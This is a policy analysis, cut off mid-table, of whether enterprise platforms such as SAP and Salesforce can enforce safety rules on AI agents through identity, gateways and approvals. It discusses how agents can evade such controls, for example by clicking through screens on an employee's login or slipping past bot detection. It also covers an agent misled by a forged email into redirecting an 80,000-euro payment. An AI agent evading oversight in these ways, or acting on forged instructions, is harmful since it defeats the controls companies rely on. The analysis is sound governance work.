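# Enterprise software platforms as enforcement points for AI agent safety

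## What is the proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work?

The proposal is to use enterprise software to enforce safety rules on AI agents whose makers may be unknown, careless or beyond a regulator's reach. Most large companies keep their accounts, customer files, staff records and service tickets in software from a few vendors, among them SAP, Salesforce, Workday, ServiceNow, Oracle and Microsoft. Many of these companies now give some of their office work to AI agents, programs that can read an invoice, look up an order and update a file with little supervision. An agent usually needs access to the vendor's software to do this work, and the vendor could set conditions on that access. It could demand to know whose agent it is, limit what the agent may do, log every action and keep the ability to cut the agent off. Other private firms have similar control over access to their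 services. Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry, and card networks set terms for the merchants who take cards.

### The basic terms, and a payment of 80,000 euros

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take a series of actions toward a goal. It differs from an ordinary AI tool in degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or specification of how to do so. A chatbot that drafts a reminder letter has much less agency than a program that sends the letter, waits a week and then blocks the customer's credit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead counts only systems that act without a human approving each action. By that test, a program would stop being an agent if a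 manager had to approve everything it did. The graded definition fits office software better, because requiring human approval for some actions is one of the main controls a vendor can impose.

A system of record is the software that holds a company's authoritative data on some matter. If a spreadsheet and the ledger disagree about what the company owes a supplier, the accountants go by the ledger. The main vendors hold different things:

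- SAP: the ledger, purchase orders and the supplier file, including each supplier's bank account.
- Oracle: similar financial records, such as the accounts that a company closes at the end of each month.
- Salesforce: customer accounts, sales in progress and support cases.
- Workday: staff files, with pay, job history and performance reviews.
- ServiceNow: tickets, such as a fault report or a request for access to a system.
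- Microsoft: ledgers and customer files in its Dynamics 365 products, and email, documents and chat in Microsoft 365.

Microsoft 365 is more a workplace suite than a system of record, since it holds the email about an invoice rather than the ledger entry. It still belongs here because much of what an agent acts on arrives by email, and people often give their approvals in a chat window or a shared document. Microsoft also sells Entra, which manages logins and now has a version that issues identities to agents.

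A manufacturer might use an AI agent for accounts payable, which means checking and paying suppliers' bills. An email arrives with new bank details for a supplier. The agent finds the supplier in the ledger, overwrites the old account number and pays 80,000 euros against an open invoice. This is routine work if the supplier has changed banks, but if a fraudster wrote the email, the fraudster gets the money and the company still owes the supplier.

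The agent makes these changes through an application programming interface (API), the documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. It sends one request to change the bank details and another to release the payment. Each request carries an access token, a credential that lets a program act within stated limits until it expires or someone revokes it. The token might permit changes to supplier files but no payments above 10,000 euros. Every request passes through a gateway, a checkpoint that can allow the change of bank details, hold the payment until a person has phoned the supplier, or refuse both.

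A valid token shows only that someone gave the program technical permission. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols cannot establish who is legally responsible for an agent, or whether the person who authorized it had the right to do so.

Two newer standards build on this machinery. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by the AI company Anthropic, is an open standard that lets agents find and use tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a server that exposes data and a client inside the AI application that connects to it. A vendor such as SAP could run a server for its ledger. Developers then need only one connection method instead of writing a new one for every data source. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits, four times as many as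 at the start of the year. Developers have clearly adopted the standard, though downloads are a loose measure because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard by which agents pass work to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the standard, counts Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among its founding organisations and dates the first stable version to March 2026. With A2A, the manufacturer's agent could ask the supplier's agent to confirm the new account, or hand the whole payment to an agent inside the ledger software. The standard covers only the handover. The Agentic AI Foundation says that what an agent does inside its own process is "exactly what A2A does not describe". A ledger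 vendor that receives a task this way therefore gets no information about how the other agent arrived at the request.

### The argument in steps

The case for enforcement through these vendors runs as follows.

1. To do office work of any consequence, an agent has to read or change a company's records.
2. A few vendors run the software that holds those records.
3. Each request reaches the vendor's software before it takes effect, and that software can refuse it.
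4. One vendor's rule therefore binds agents from many developers, and the vendor does not have to inspect their models.

The conclusion is attractive because most safety work has gone into the models, and a company that receives an agent's requests can rarely check that work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares work on the model to driver training and work on the agent's surroundings to traffic lights and roundabouts. Traffic lights work even on untrained drivers, and controls in the agent's surroundings similarly don't depend on how the model was trained. These outside controls may also last longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fine-tuning (further training, which anyone with a copy of the model can do) removes the controls inside a model, while controls in the platform around it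 can persist. For example, a payment limit in the ledger still applies no matter how someone has changed the agent's model.

Each premise can fail, though. Some consequential work bypasses the records. For example, an agent could pay the 80,000 euros on the bank's own website, and the ledger would show the payment only afterwards. A company that runs SAP's software on its own servers may not send its agents' requests through any system SAP operates, so whether vendors host the software matters more than how many vendors there are. An agent can also log in through the ordinary screens with an employee's password, in which case the vendor's software can't identify it as an agent and refuse it. Finally, a rule can examine only the request it receives, and a request to change a supplier's bank account looks the same whether the supplier or a fraudster prompted it.

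### Host, gate and registry

A vendor can stand in three quite different relations to an agent, and its power differs a great deal between them.

An enterprise software vendor may host a native agent, which runs inside the vendor's own software. The vendor then has access to the agent's instructions, the documents the agent read and the actions it took. The vendor may also control access for an outside agent, which runs elsewhere and connects through an API. Or it may keep a registry of agents that run elsewhere, with their owners and permissions, including agents that never send its software a request. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, explains why a host has more information than a vendor that only controls access. The company operating an agent generally has access to all its outputs, while the provider of a tool knows only the outputs that concern its own service.

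This matters in practice for the 80,000 euros. A host could find that the only basis for the new bank account was an email from an address the company had never dealt with. A gate would receive only two well-formed requests with a valid token. A registry would list the manufacturer's accounts payable agent and the finance manager responsible for it, but that entry can't block anything unless a gateway checks it before letting the agent through.

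Vendors naturally prefer to host the agents themselves. Colwell, a strategist at Workday, which sells such a platform, argues in *Why AI Needs a System of Record (and Vice Versa)* that when agents run inside the platform, role-based access, regional rules, audit requirements and segregation of duties apply automatically, as they do to any other transaction. Segregation of duties is the accounting rule that whoever changes a supplier's bank details may not also release the payment. It would block the manufacturer's agent at the second step, without the software having to judge whether the email was genuine. This is a real advantage, but only if the company has not given one agent both roles, which is tempting when the agent is meant to do the whole job. Colwell offers no figures on whether agents inside a platform go wrong less often than agents outside. Her argument also doesn't rule out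 a vendor applying the same rules to outside agents at the API.

### Where the idea comes from

The agent-specific version of this idea goes back to a series of papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposed identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Chan and colleagues expected the companies that operate agents for users to do most of this, since all of an agent's inputs and outputs already pass through their systems. But anyone can avoid those companies by downloading an open model, building an agent around it and running it on their own machines. To cover such cases, Chan and colleagues looked to the cloud companies that rent out computing power, and to "tool and service providers as distributed enforcement mechanisms". Their example was a bank that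 restricts access for agents without identifiers from trusted operators. The present proposal gives the bank's role to a ledger vendor.

Chan and colleagues also describe two risks. An agent could bypass the API by imitating a human user, although they think many developers would stay with APIs because they are more convenient. And if useful services admit only agents from certified operators, users come under pressure to choose those operators, whose logging may be invasive and whose agents may not suit them. The paper suggests several less restrictive options. Identifiers could be free and open, following the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website security certificates. Only high-risk services might require them. Or the law could allow access without an identifier, but count having one in the user's favour when deciding liability.

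The next paper worked out what an identifier would have to be. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, describe an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes, attached to one running instance of a system. An attribute might be a safety certificate or a record of earlier incidents. The instance matters because two copies of the same agent can behave differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. For a ledger vendor to rely on such an ID, four things have to hold:

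- the ID that arrives is the one its author created;
- the claimed author is the real author;
- the ID belongs to the agent that presents it;
- the vendor trusts the author.

Cryptographic signatures can handle much of the first two. Tying the ID to the agent that presents it is harder, because a thief can attach a genuine ID to another program. Signatures also can't ensure that an author is honest. Existing access tokens are not enough because they identify a user or device within one service and can't identify an agent across services.

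Chan and colleagues, who first worked out the ID scheme, recommended limited experimentation and named financial transactions as one of the best places to start. They suggested that services slow down requests without an ID but still accept them. A vendor that refused unidentified agents would be going further than they recommended. There is a fair case for refusing them when the request is to change a supplier's bank account, because a delay of a few seconds would not have prevented the loss of the 80,000 euros.

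*Infrastructure for AI Agents* widened the list to include anything outside an agent that shapes how it interacts with the world. It sorts these tools by purpose: attributing actions to someone, shaping interactions, and detecting and repairing harm. Several of them suit a system of record well. An agent channel separates agents' traffic from people's, so a vendor could shut out every agent during an attack while the accounts department kept working. An oversight layer monitors what an agent is about to do and lets a person step in. A rollback undoes what an agent has done, which is easy for a changed bank account number but much harder for a payment that has already been sent. Chan and colleagues observe that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few firms adopt them, whereas an ID is useless until others recognise it. A single vendor could therefore introduce approvals and reversals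 on its own, but would need other firms to take part for the rest to work.

The same paper cites TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, as a warning about certificates. TRUSTe often carried out no checks, and one researcher found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A vendor that admits agents because they are certified could similarly attract untrustworthy ones.

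*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes up this work and describes external infrastructure for agents as increasingly important for security, but less mature at detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. Researchers have also looked for alternatives to universal registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting "canaries", which are distinctive words or meanings, in what an unknown agent reads. The agent's vendor can then search its own systems for them to find the owner. In tests on real agents, word-based canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide, and meaning-based ones remained effective under attack. Canaries would help the manufacturer find out whose agent had probed its systems, but they would not hold a payment before it goes through.

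### Kraakman's conditions as tests

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. He had accountants and lawyers in mind. A fraudulent company, for example, has trouble selling its shares without an auditor's signature. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied Kraakman's four conditions for such liability to internet companies. The conditions also apply to software vendors, with one difficulty. Kraakman wrote about wrongdoers, but an agent that misreads an invoice has malfunctioned rather than committed misconduct. In such cases, the party that the law hopes to influence is the company that deployed the agent.

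For the proposal to work, there must be serious misconduct that workable penalties cannot deter. That depends on whether the people behind an agent already have enough reason to behave. A manufacturer that sends 80,000 euros to a fraudster bears the loss itself, so it has a strong reason to be careful and the case for an extra enforcer is weak. The case is stronger when the loss falls on others, such as employees whose salary data an agent leaks. It is also stronger when the culprit is abroad and unknown, or when a company does not know what its own agents are doing.

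The gatekeeper's own incentives must be missing or inadequate. Even without legal pressure, vendors have some reason to control agents, because customers want to trust their ledgers. But vendors also have reasons to hold back, since agent traffic can bring in revenue and customers complain when payments are blocked. A vendor that sells its own agents also has a motive to treat them more leniently than other companies' agents. The test of these incentives is to compare the controls vendors require of every customer with those they offer only as optional settings. Badly drawn law can make the incentives worse, as Zittrain shows with two American defamation cases. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter because the court believed it did not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 its rival Prodigy faced the stricter standard for publishers because it did screen its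 message boards. Congress soon overrode the second decision. If inspecting agents makes a vendor liable for whatever it misses, its lawyers will advise it to inspect less.

The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever else the market offers. This is the hardest condition for the proposal to meet, and it depends on how much agent activity passes through the platforms, whether agents can get round the API, and whether a customer can switch the rule off. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) helps explain when a gatekeeper will be willing. An auditor depends on the client it polices, and the client can take its business elsewhere. The large firms that regulators have since enlisted are usually in the opposite position. Facebook polices app developers who need Facebook, and American Express polices the call centres it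 hires. A software vendor is in both positions. It can drop the developer of an outside agent with little loss, as Facebook can drop an app developer, but it depends on the manufacturer that pays for its software, much as an auditor depends on its client. Vendors would probably be strict about which agents may connect and much more lenient about what a paying customer lets its agents do. The expense of moving a company's ledger to another vendor reduces the pressure to be lenient somewhat, since an annoyed customer cannot leave quickly.

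The last condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. In Zittrain's summary, Kraakman distinguishes three kinds of gatekeeper. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches a client closely over time, and a whistleblower reports what it finds. Software can easily apply a bouncer's rules, such as refusing entry without a token or blocking payments for two days after a change of bank details unless a person confirms them. Deciding whether an email really came from the supplier is a chaperone's job. It takes context that a gate does not have, and both wrongly blocking a payment and wrongly allowing one can do serious damage. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how much of the harm simple rules can prevent. In the payment case, a waiting period and a phone call would probably prevent most of it, but that is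 a favourable example, because accountants have long known this fraud and have a routine for it.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties. For agents, those third parties would include suppliers who wait longer to be paid and small developers who cannot afford certification.

These conditions apply to compelled gatekeeping. A vendor that sets rules voluntarily needs to meet only the ones about reliability and cost. The bar is higher still for a legal duty. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with the direct liability of the firms and individuals at fault, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. The obvious alternative here is to make the company that runs an agent pay for all the damage the agent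 causes and let the company buy whatever checks it wants. That is a serious rival to the proposal wherever the company is solvent and easy to find, as most of SAP's customers are.

Van Loo documents how American regulators have already required leading firms in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals to write inspection rights into their contracts and to drop partners who break the rules. He withholds judgment on the results, but warns that poor design could create a large area of unaccountable authority, because these decisions escape the public consultation required for a regulator's own rules. Zittrain had a related worry about software that its maker can alter or disable remotely. He thought regulators should not use this power even where it would work, because it makes it too easy to turn a short-term panic into a long-term restriction. Enterprise platforms are this kind of software,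 and a vendor can change the rules for thousands of companies overnight.

### Harms that never reach the records

Even perfect controls on access to every company's records would not prevent a large part of what people fear from agents. The risks listed in *Visibility into AI Agents* include cloned voices in telephone scams, mass-produced fake news, persuasive influence campaigns, and help with designing biological or chemical weapons. None of these requires a company's records, and neither does a military drone or an agent that breaks into a stranger's server or copies itself to other machines. Ansari rates none of his twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models, and such a state does not need to ask a software vendor for access.

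Other harms pass through the platform as actions that no rule forbids. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff with a slight bias over several years. Each hire would be a valid staff record, and the bias would show only across many companies. Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high together would likewise enter valid prices. An agent with permission to read customer data can read it and then leak it through another channel.

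The payment to the supplier also involves activity that the vendor doesn't see. The fraudster may well use his own agent to study the manufacturer, imitate the supplier's style and write the email. That agent never sends a request to the ledger, so the first request the vendor receives comes from the victim's agent, which has a valid token and a registered owner.

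## How much agent activity passes through these platforms?

Probably only a minority of workplace agents run inside the software that holds the records they use, though many of the others must go through it to change those records. Nobody seems to have published a count of agent actions across all of a company's systems, so an estimate has to rest on vendors' figures for their own products, surveys of their customers, and the ways an agent can reach a record.

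### Four routes to the records

The manufacturer's accounts payable agent could get at the supplier file in four ways.

An agent may run inside SAP's own software, where SAP can follow its work and stop it partway through. But even SAP's own agents may now do some of their work elsewhere. SAP (2026) describes a desktop app for its AI assistant, Joule, that runs on the employee's machine and uses local files and applications.

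An outside agent may send requests to the platform through an API or an MCP server. The vendor then sees only the agent's requests, but it can refuse any of them or limit their number. It can also set terms, as SAP has done with its API policy, and charge fees, as Salesforce has done.

An agent could operate the screen as a person would, by taking a picture of the page, finding the right button and clicking it. If it uses an employee's login to change a bank account, the vendor's software records the change as the employee's. The vendor can still block anything the employee isn't allowed to do, such as making a payment above her limit, but it can't apply a rule meant only for agents. A rule that holds all payments for two days after a change of bank details would also delay the agent's payments, because it applies to people too.

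An agent could also work on a copy of the data. Many companies export their records to a separate database for analysis and run agents there. The vendor can refuse or limit the export, but it can't see what agents do with the data afterward. An agent can't pay anyone from a copy, but it can leak the customer list, or draw up a list of customers to refuse credit, which a clerk then enters into the vendor's platform.

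Whichever route an agent takes, the vendor often doesn't run its own software. Inside IT's *SAP-Fachkräfte nicht bereit für die KI-Zukunft* (2026) reports a December survey by SAP user groups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which 48% of respondents said their company runs SAP mainly on its own premises, 39% said it has a mixture, and 11% said it runs SAP mainly in the cloud. On a company's own servers, SAP's software still checks permissions, but the company's administrators set them, and SAP cannot watch an agent or cut it off. A new safety rule from SAP would reach these customers only when they installed it.

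### Where agents run

The largest numbers come from vendors counting activity on their own products. Salesforce reports an average of 13 agents per business and a total output of 734 million "Agentic Work Units", its own unit, by April 2026. It also reports that the number of activated agents nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026, and that actions per account grew by 31% a month. That monthly rate compounds to roughly fiftyfold growth over the period.

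These figures describe unusually committed customers. Forkast's *The Agentic Enterprise Beyond the Survivorship Bias* points out that the index includes only businesses that kept agents in production every month, so it leaves out companies that tried agents and gave up. It also covers only agents built on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for native agents, so fiftyfold growth there doesn't rule out faster growth elsewhere. MyBusinessFuture, a business news site, reports more than 230,000 organisations for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, and more than 18,000 deals for Agentforce. But in a count of organisations, one with a single forgotten trial counts the same as one with a thousand busy agents.

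Customers give a very different picture from the vendors. DSAG (2026), the German-speaking SAP user group, surveyed 198 companies between December 2025 and January 2026, and 43% of them had implemented some use of AI. Among those, the share with AI in production or use was:

- 77% with tools from other suppliers
- 3% with SAP's own tools

That 3% is two or three companies out of about 85. The gap was narrower among early projects, with 62% running a proof of concept on other suppliers' tools and 26% on SAP's, so SAP's share may have grown since. Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026) reports that DSAG's chairman, Jens Hungershausen, said in October that most member companies still relied on AI from outside SAP.

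The DSAG survey is the best evidence on the question, but it covers uses of AI in general. A company that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent posts invoices, and Hungershausen warned against comparing standard language-model tools with AI built into SAP processes. Because drafting letters requires no access to the ledger, the share of ledger-changing agents that run on SAP's tools could be well above 3%.

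DSAG also groups all other suppliers together, so it doesn't show how Joule compares with Microsoft Copilot. SAPinsider's *AI Adoption and Maturity in the SAP Ecosystem* (2026) found that one group of SAP customers made heavy use of Microsoft, OpenAI and Joule. Companies with the widest staff adoption of AI used a broader range of tools, and Microsoft was their most common partner. If other companies follow the same path, they will spread their agents across more suppliers as they gain experience.

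A Microsoft agent that reads an email about a new bank account in Microsoft 365 and then changes the account in SAP is native to the first platform but an outside agent to the second. So most agents may run inside a few large platforms, while a typical agent may still change records on a different platform from the one it runs on. In that case, the vendor whose platform holds the records would usually control only the agent's access to them.

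Some tasks involve three or four suppliers. ERP Today's *Who Governs AI Agents When Workflows Cross Platforms?* describes agents that the IT services firm HCLTech is building with Google Cloud and ServiceNow. An assistant on the factory floor might flag a quality fault and start a repair job. Google supplies the model, ServiceNow runs the workflow, and the order and maintenance records may sit in SAP. Each vendor logs its own part, and ERP Today asks which log is authoritative when the action was wrong. The customer has to decide, since no vendor can decide for the others.

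Market share shows who holds the records, but it is a poor guide to who runs the AI. Every company in the DSAG sample uses SAP's software, yet hardly any had SAP's AI in production. Market shares could also change. The analyst firm Futurum reports in *Salesforce's Agentic Enterprise Index* that 63% of buyers are open to switching vendor, with AI capabilities as a key trigger. Fewer may actually switch, because moving a ledger is slow and expensive.

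Many companies still have little agent traffic. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 57% of German companies use some form of AI, almost three times the share two years earlier. In a sponsored survey, SAPinsider's *Orchestrating AI-Driven Process Transformation in SAP-Centric Enterprises* (2026) found that 43% of respondents' organisations used no AI in SAP-related processes. MyBusinessFuture cites a McKinsey survey in which 62% of companies were experimenting with agents and 23% were scaling up at least one agent system in part of the business.

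Customers are still forming habits about which agents they use, and vendors are trying to shape those habits. According to Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), SAP is letting customers run Joule agents free until the end of December 2026 and has not said what they will cost afterwards. SAP has also opened some of its agents to customers who still run older systems on their own servers, if they have committed to moving to the cloud. Both steps encourage customers to use native agents, which SAP can supervise most closely.

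### Salesforce sends the agent outside

Salesforce, by contrast, is opening its platform to outside agents. Its co-founder Parker Harris publicly asked why anyone should ever log into Salesforce again, and the company responded with Headless 360. Salesforce says the product makes the platform's functions available as API calls, MCP tools and typed commands, with no browser needed. In August Salesforce (2026) added an MCP server, still in open beta, for agents that run in Claude, ChatGPT, the coding tool Cursor and elsewhere. Through the server, an agent can look up the actions available in a customer's system and carry them out. The customer's existing permissions, validation rules and workflows apply to each action.

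Salesforce partnered with Anthropic a week later. Salesforce (2026) describes a plugin for Claude with 37 prebuilt sales skills. A salesperson might ask Claude to review a deal and update the forecast. Claude works out the change in its own application, and the plugin routes it through Salesforce so that the customer's business rules apply. An administrator connects the plugin once for the whole sales team and manages permissions centrally.

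Under this arrangement, the records stay inside Salesforce while the agent runs outside it. Salesforce can no longer see the conversation, including any forged email behind the new forecast, but it can still refuse the update, which is the most important part of the proposal. Having one administrator set everyone's permissions is convenient, but it means a single careless setting affects all users. Salesforce promises in its announcement that rules will hold, but it gives no test results.

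The same partnership also puts Claude inside Salesforce, where it powers some Agentforce products and is the default model in Slack. Claude therefore reaches the same customer file both through products Salesforce hosts and from outside, where Salesforce controls access, so knowing which company's model an agent uses doesn't show how much the platform vendor can observe.

Writing about consumers and shops in *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expected a contest between "agentic walled gardens", where a few large firms decide which agents may deal with each other, and an open web of agents. Headless 360 combines the two, since an agent can come from almost anywhere but has to accept the rules of the platform that holds the records. That is close to ideal for the present proposal, as long as agents use the official interface.

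### Agents that click

Some agent activity may bypass the platforms' APIs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that limits on APIs cannot contain agents that work through the screen. They write about consumer platforms, such as Google's search engine and Amazon's shop, which earn money by steering people's attention. An agent that goes straight to the product its user wants ignores the advertisements, so the platform has a motive to resist it.

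1. It can build its own agent. But Amazon's agent can only shop at Amazon, and users want one agent for the flight, the hotel and the taxi.
2. It can restrict its API or charge heavily for it. This works on agents that use the API and does nothing about those that click and scroll.
3. It can sabotage the clicking agents, for example with text or images that mislead an agent and that a person would overlook.

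The third option follows from the platform's inability to reliably tell an agent from a person. Any trap has to be in front of every user, so it must be invisible to people. It also has to work on agents whose models the platform knows nothing about. Lin and colleagues do not recommend such traps. They also retreat somewhat from their title when they answer objections, accepting that platforms and agents can cooperate profitably and calling sabotage "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one".

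The second step also applies to business software, and it is a serious problem for the proposal, because an API rule that requires an agent ID doesn't stop an agent that logs in as the finance clerk. The third step applies poorly. A ledger vendor earns its money from subscriptions, and hiding misleading text in its payment screens would endanger the accounts it is paid to protect. A vendor that charges per employee does have a different financial motive to hinder agents, since one login operated by an agent might do the work of ten people.

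Business software also has better defences than a public website. One is bot detection, which looks for clicks that come too fast or too regularly, or from a data centre's network address. It catches crude agents, but a more sophisticated agent can slow down, and one running in a clerk's browser has the clerk's network address. False alarms are also a problem. Companies have for years used simple scripts to fill in the screens of old software that lacks an API, and blocking a payroll script by mistake would do serious harm. When a platform suspects a bot, asking for a second confirmation is therefore safer than refusing the action.

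Vendors can also use contract terms as a defence. SAP knows who its customers are, which Google often doesn't, and can forbid them to run agents on employees' logins. Large companies with audit departments will mostly comply. The terms won't deter a thief with a stolen password, and the vendor still has to discover a violation before it can act.

The most promising answer is to give each agent its own login and limits, even when it uses the screen. The vendor can then identify the agent by its account name and apply agent-only rules again. This depends on the employer, and it fails if an employee installs an agent on her laptop and lets it use a session she has already opened.

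APIs are also more convenient for agents, as Chan and colleagues expected, and Headless 360 makes them even easier to use. Rothschild and colleagues add that an agent on a website can do only what the existing forms allow. Agents will probably keep clicking through screens longest in old systems without a good API, and many company ledgers run on such systems. In the DSAG survey of early 2026, 54% of companies still used SAP's older generation of ledger software, in some cases alongside the newer one.

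### A thousand invented actions

An example with invented numbers shows why the share of agents passing through a platform can mislead. Suppose the manufacturer's agents take 1,000 actions in a week, with the split and possible losses below. The vendor "can check" an action if it can tell that an agent is acting and can refuse the action before it takes effect.

| Route | Actions | Possible loss per action | Total possible loss | Can the vendor check it? |
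|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native agent | 200 | €500 | €100,000 | Yes |
| API or MCP | 300 | €2,000 | €600,000 | Yes |
| Screen, with an employee's login | 100 | €2,000 | €200,000 | No |
| Copy of the data | 400 | €250 | €100,000 | No |
| All routes | 1,000 | | €1,000,000 | |

The vendor can check 500 of the 1,000 actions, or 50%. Those actions account for €700,000 of the €1,000,000 in possible loss, or 70%. The share weighted by loss is higher here because most of the unchecked actions are low-stakes analysis on the copy.

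If ten of the 100 screen actions are payments of €80,000 each, the possible loss on the screen route rises to €980,000 and the total to €1,780,000, so the vendor can check only 39% of the total. If ten of the API actions are those payments instead, the vendor can check 83%. The share by number of actions is 50% in both cases. The route taken by ten payments matters far more than the route taken by the other 990 actions, which suggests that a vendor or regulator with limited resources should first make sure that payments and changes of bank details can't go through an unidentified login. If the manufacturer gave its screen agents their own logins, the vendor could check 94% of the possible loss even when the ten payments take the screen route.

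The copy may be riskier than it appears in the table. If a single action on the copy leaked the staff file and cost 2 million euros, the original 70% would fall to 23%. The vendor could prevent such a leak only at the export, perhaps months earlier.

These percentages are also upper limits on what the vendor would prevent, because a fraudulent payment can pass every check. If the manufacturer runs the ledger on its own servers, the manufacturer runs the checks too, and the vendor's share is zero.

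### Other places to stop an agent

The platform vendor is one of several firms that an agent depends on. The others miss different agent activity, and some can reach agents that work through the platform's user interface and agents that work on copied data.

| Control point | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform vendor, such as SAP | Requests for its own records | Any single request | The reasons for a request; who is really clicking; work on copies |
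| Model developer, such as Anthropic | Text that goes into its hosted model and comes out, on all four routes | A single reply, or a customer's whole account | Whether an action took effect; agents built on downloaded models |
| Cloud host | Who rents a machine, how busy it is and where its traffic goes | The whole machine | The content of encrypted traffic; the purpose of an action |
| Identity provider, such as Microsoft's Entra | Logins and token requests across many applications | A login, or all of an agent's access at once | What the agent does after login; agents in an employee's open session |
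| Employer's own devices | Programs, files and websites on company machines | An agent program, or access to a site | Agents in the cloud or on private phones |

In the payment case, the model developer may have the best information, because the email and the proposed bank account both pass through its model. But it would also need to know that the address is new and that the manufacturer requires a phone call, and it may know neither. What the developer can see also depends on how the customer buys the model. When Salesforce runs Claude through Amazon's cloud service inside Salesforce's own security boundary, Anthropic may never receive the text.

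The identity provider complements the ledger vendor best. It can issue separate logins that make screen agents recognisable, and can cut off a hijacked agent from the ledger, the email system and the customer file at once. Controls on the employer's laptops cover the remaining case, an agent working in a session that an employee has already opened. Both work well only if the employer buys them and switches them on, so they do little about a careless manufacturer. A cloud host can act without the employer's consent, but only by shutting down the machine, which would also stop every legitimate payment the agent was about to make. The ledger vendor can hold one doubtful payment while the rest go out, because its system contains both the supplier's payment history and the company's approval limits.

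## How can a platform identify agents and limit what they do?

A ledger vendor can hold one doubtful payment from an agent only if its software can identify the request as an agent's and has a rule for such requests. First, someone has to register the agent and name an owner, and the agent needs an identity and a token that carries stated limits. The platform then checks each request against a policy, sends risky ones to a person, and prevents any single agent from doing two jobs that accountants would give to different people. A gap in an early control weakens the later ones. For example, a payment limit for agents does not apply to an agent that the ledger misidentifies as a human clerk.

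### From registration to approval

Registration records who is responsible for the agent, among other things. Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for agents, splits this responsibility between an owner, who manages the technical setup, and a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a sponsor is required. The version for its Chinese cloud requires at least one for every agent identity, but the general version says only that an identity can have one. If sponsors are optional, a forgotten agent may keep its access to the supplier file with nobody to ask about it. Sponsors may also change jobs or leave, so Microsoft offers templates that pass the role to someone else when they do.

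The agent then needs an identity. It can either act under the identity of the person it is helping or have an account of its own. Borrowing the clerk's identity is easy because she already has a login and the necessary permissions, but those permissions are usually far too broad for an agent. A company grants them for everything she might need to do in a year, and relies on her judgment and limited working hours to prevent misuse. She may be able to open thousands of supplier files but opens perhaps thirty in a day, while an agent with her token can open all of them in a morning.

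SAP's guidance for developers forbids programs from passing the user's token straight on to SAP's software, because the agent would then have all of that user's permissions and no one could tell from the log that an agent had acted. The program should instead exchange the token for a new one that identifies the agent, records the user it is acting for and grants only the permissions the tool needs.

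Giving the agent its own account has the opposite weakness. Suppose an agent can read every staff file because it answers questions for the personnel department. A junior employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks for her manager's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The usual remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the user are allowed to do. The junior employee then can't get the salary, and an agent whose job is invoices can't use the clerk's right to approve travel claims.

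This works only when there is a user. If an agent runs overnight without one, there are no user permissions to intersect with *A*, so the agent's limits depend entirely on how carefully the company defined *A*.

The identity service writes these limits into the token when issuing it, but some relevant facts change later. A policy check on each request can use current information, such as whether someone changed the supplier's account yesterday or how much the agent has already paid out today. A cautious policy refuses anything that no rule expressly allows.

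For some requests, the policy requires a person's approval, and the threshold for requiring it is hard to choose. Suppose the manufacturer's agent prepares 500 payments a week, of which 40 exceed 10,000 euros and 350 exceed 1,000 euros. If each approval takes five minutes, a threshold of 10,000 euros requires about three hours of staff time a week, while a threshold of 1,000 euros requires about 29 hours, which is most of a full-time job. Someone who approves 350 payments a week will probably stop reading them.

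Segregation of duties needs less attention from people because most ledgers can already enforce it if each agent has its own account. If the agents all share one technical login, the ledger can't record which agent did what.

### The payment, request by request

Suppose the manufacturer has split the work between a supplier agent, which maintains supplier files, and a payment agent, which pays invoices. The supplier agent receives the forged email and mistakes it for a genuine notice that the supplier has changed banks.

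| Step | Request | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier agent asks for a token | The agent must be in the registry, with a current owner | It gets a one-hour token for supplier files |
| 2 | It reads the supplier's file | The token covers reading supplier files | Allowed |
| 3 | It overwrites the account number | An agent may propose new bank details, but a person must confirm them | Held until a clerk phones the supplier |
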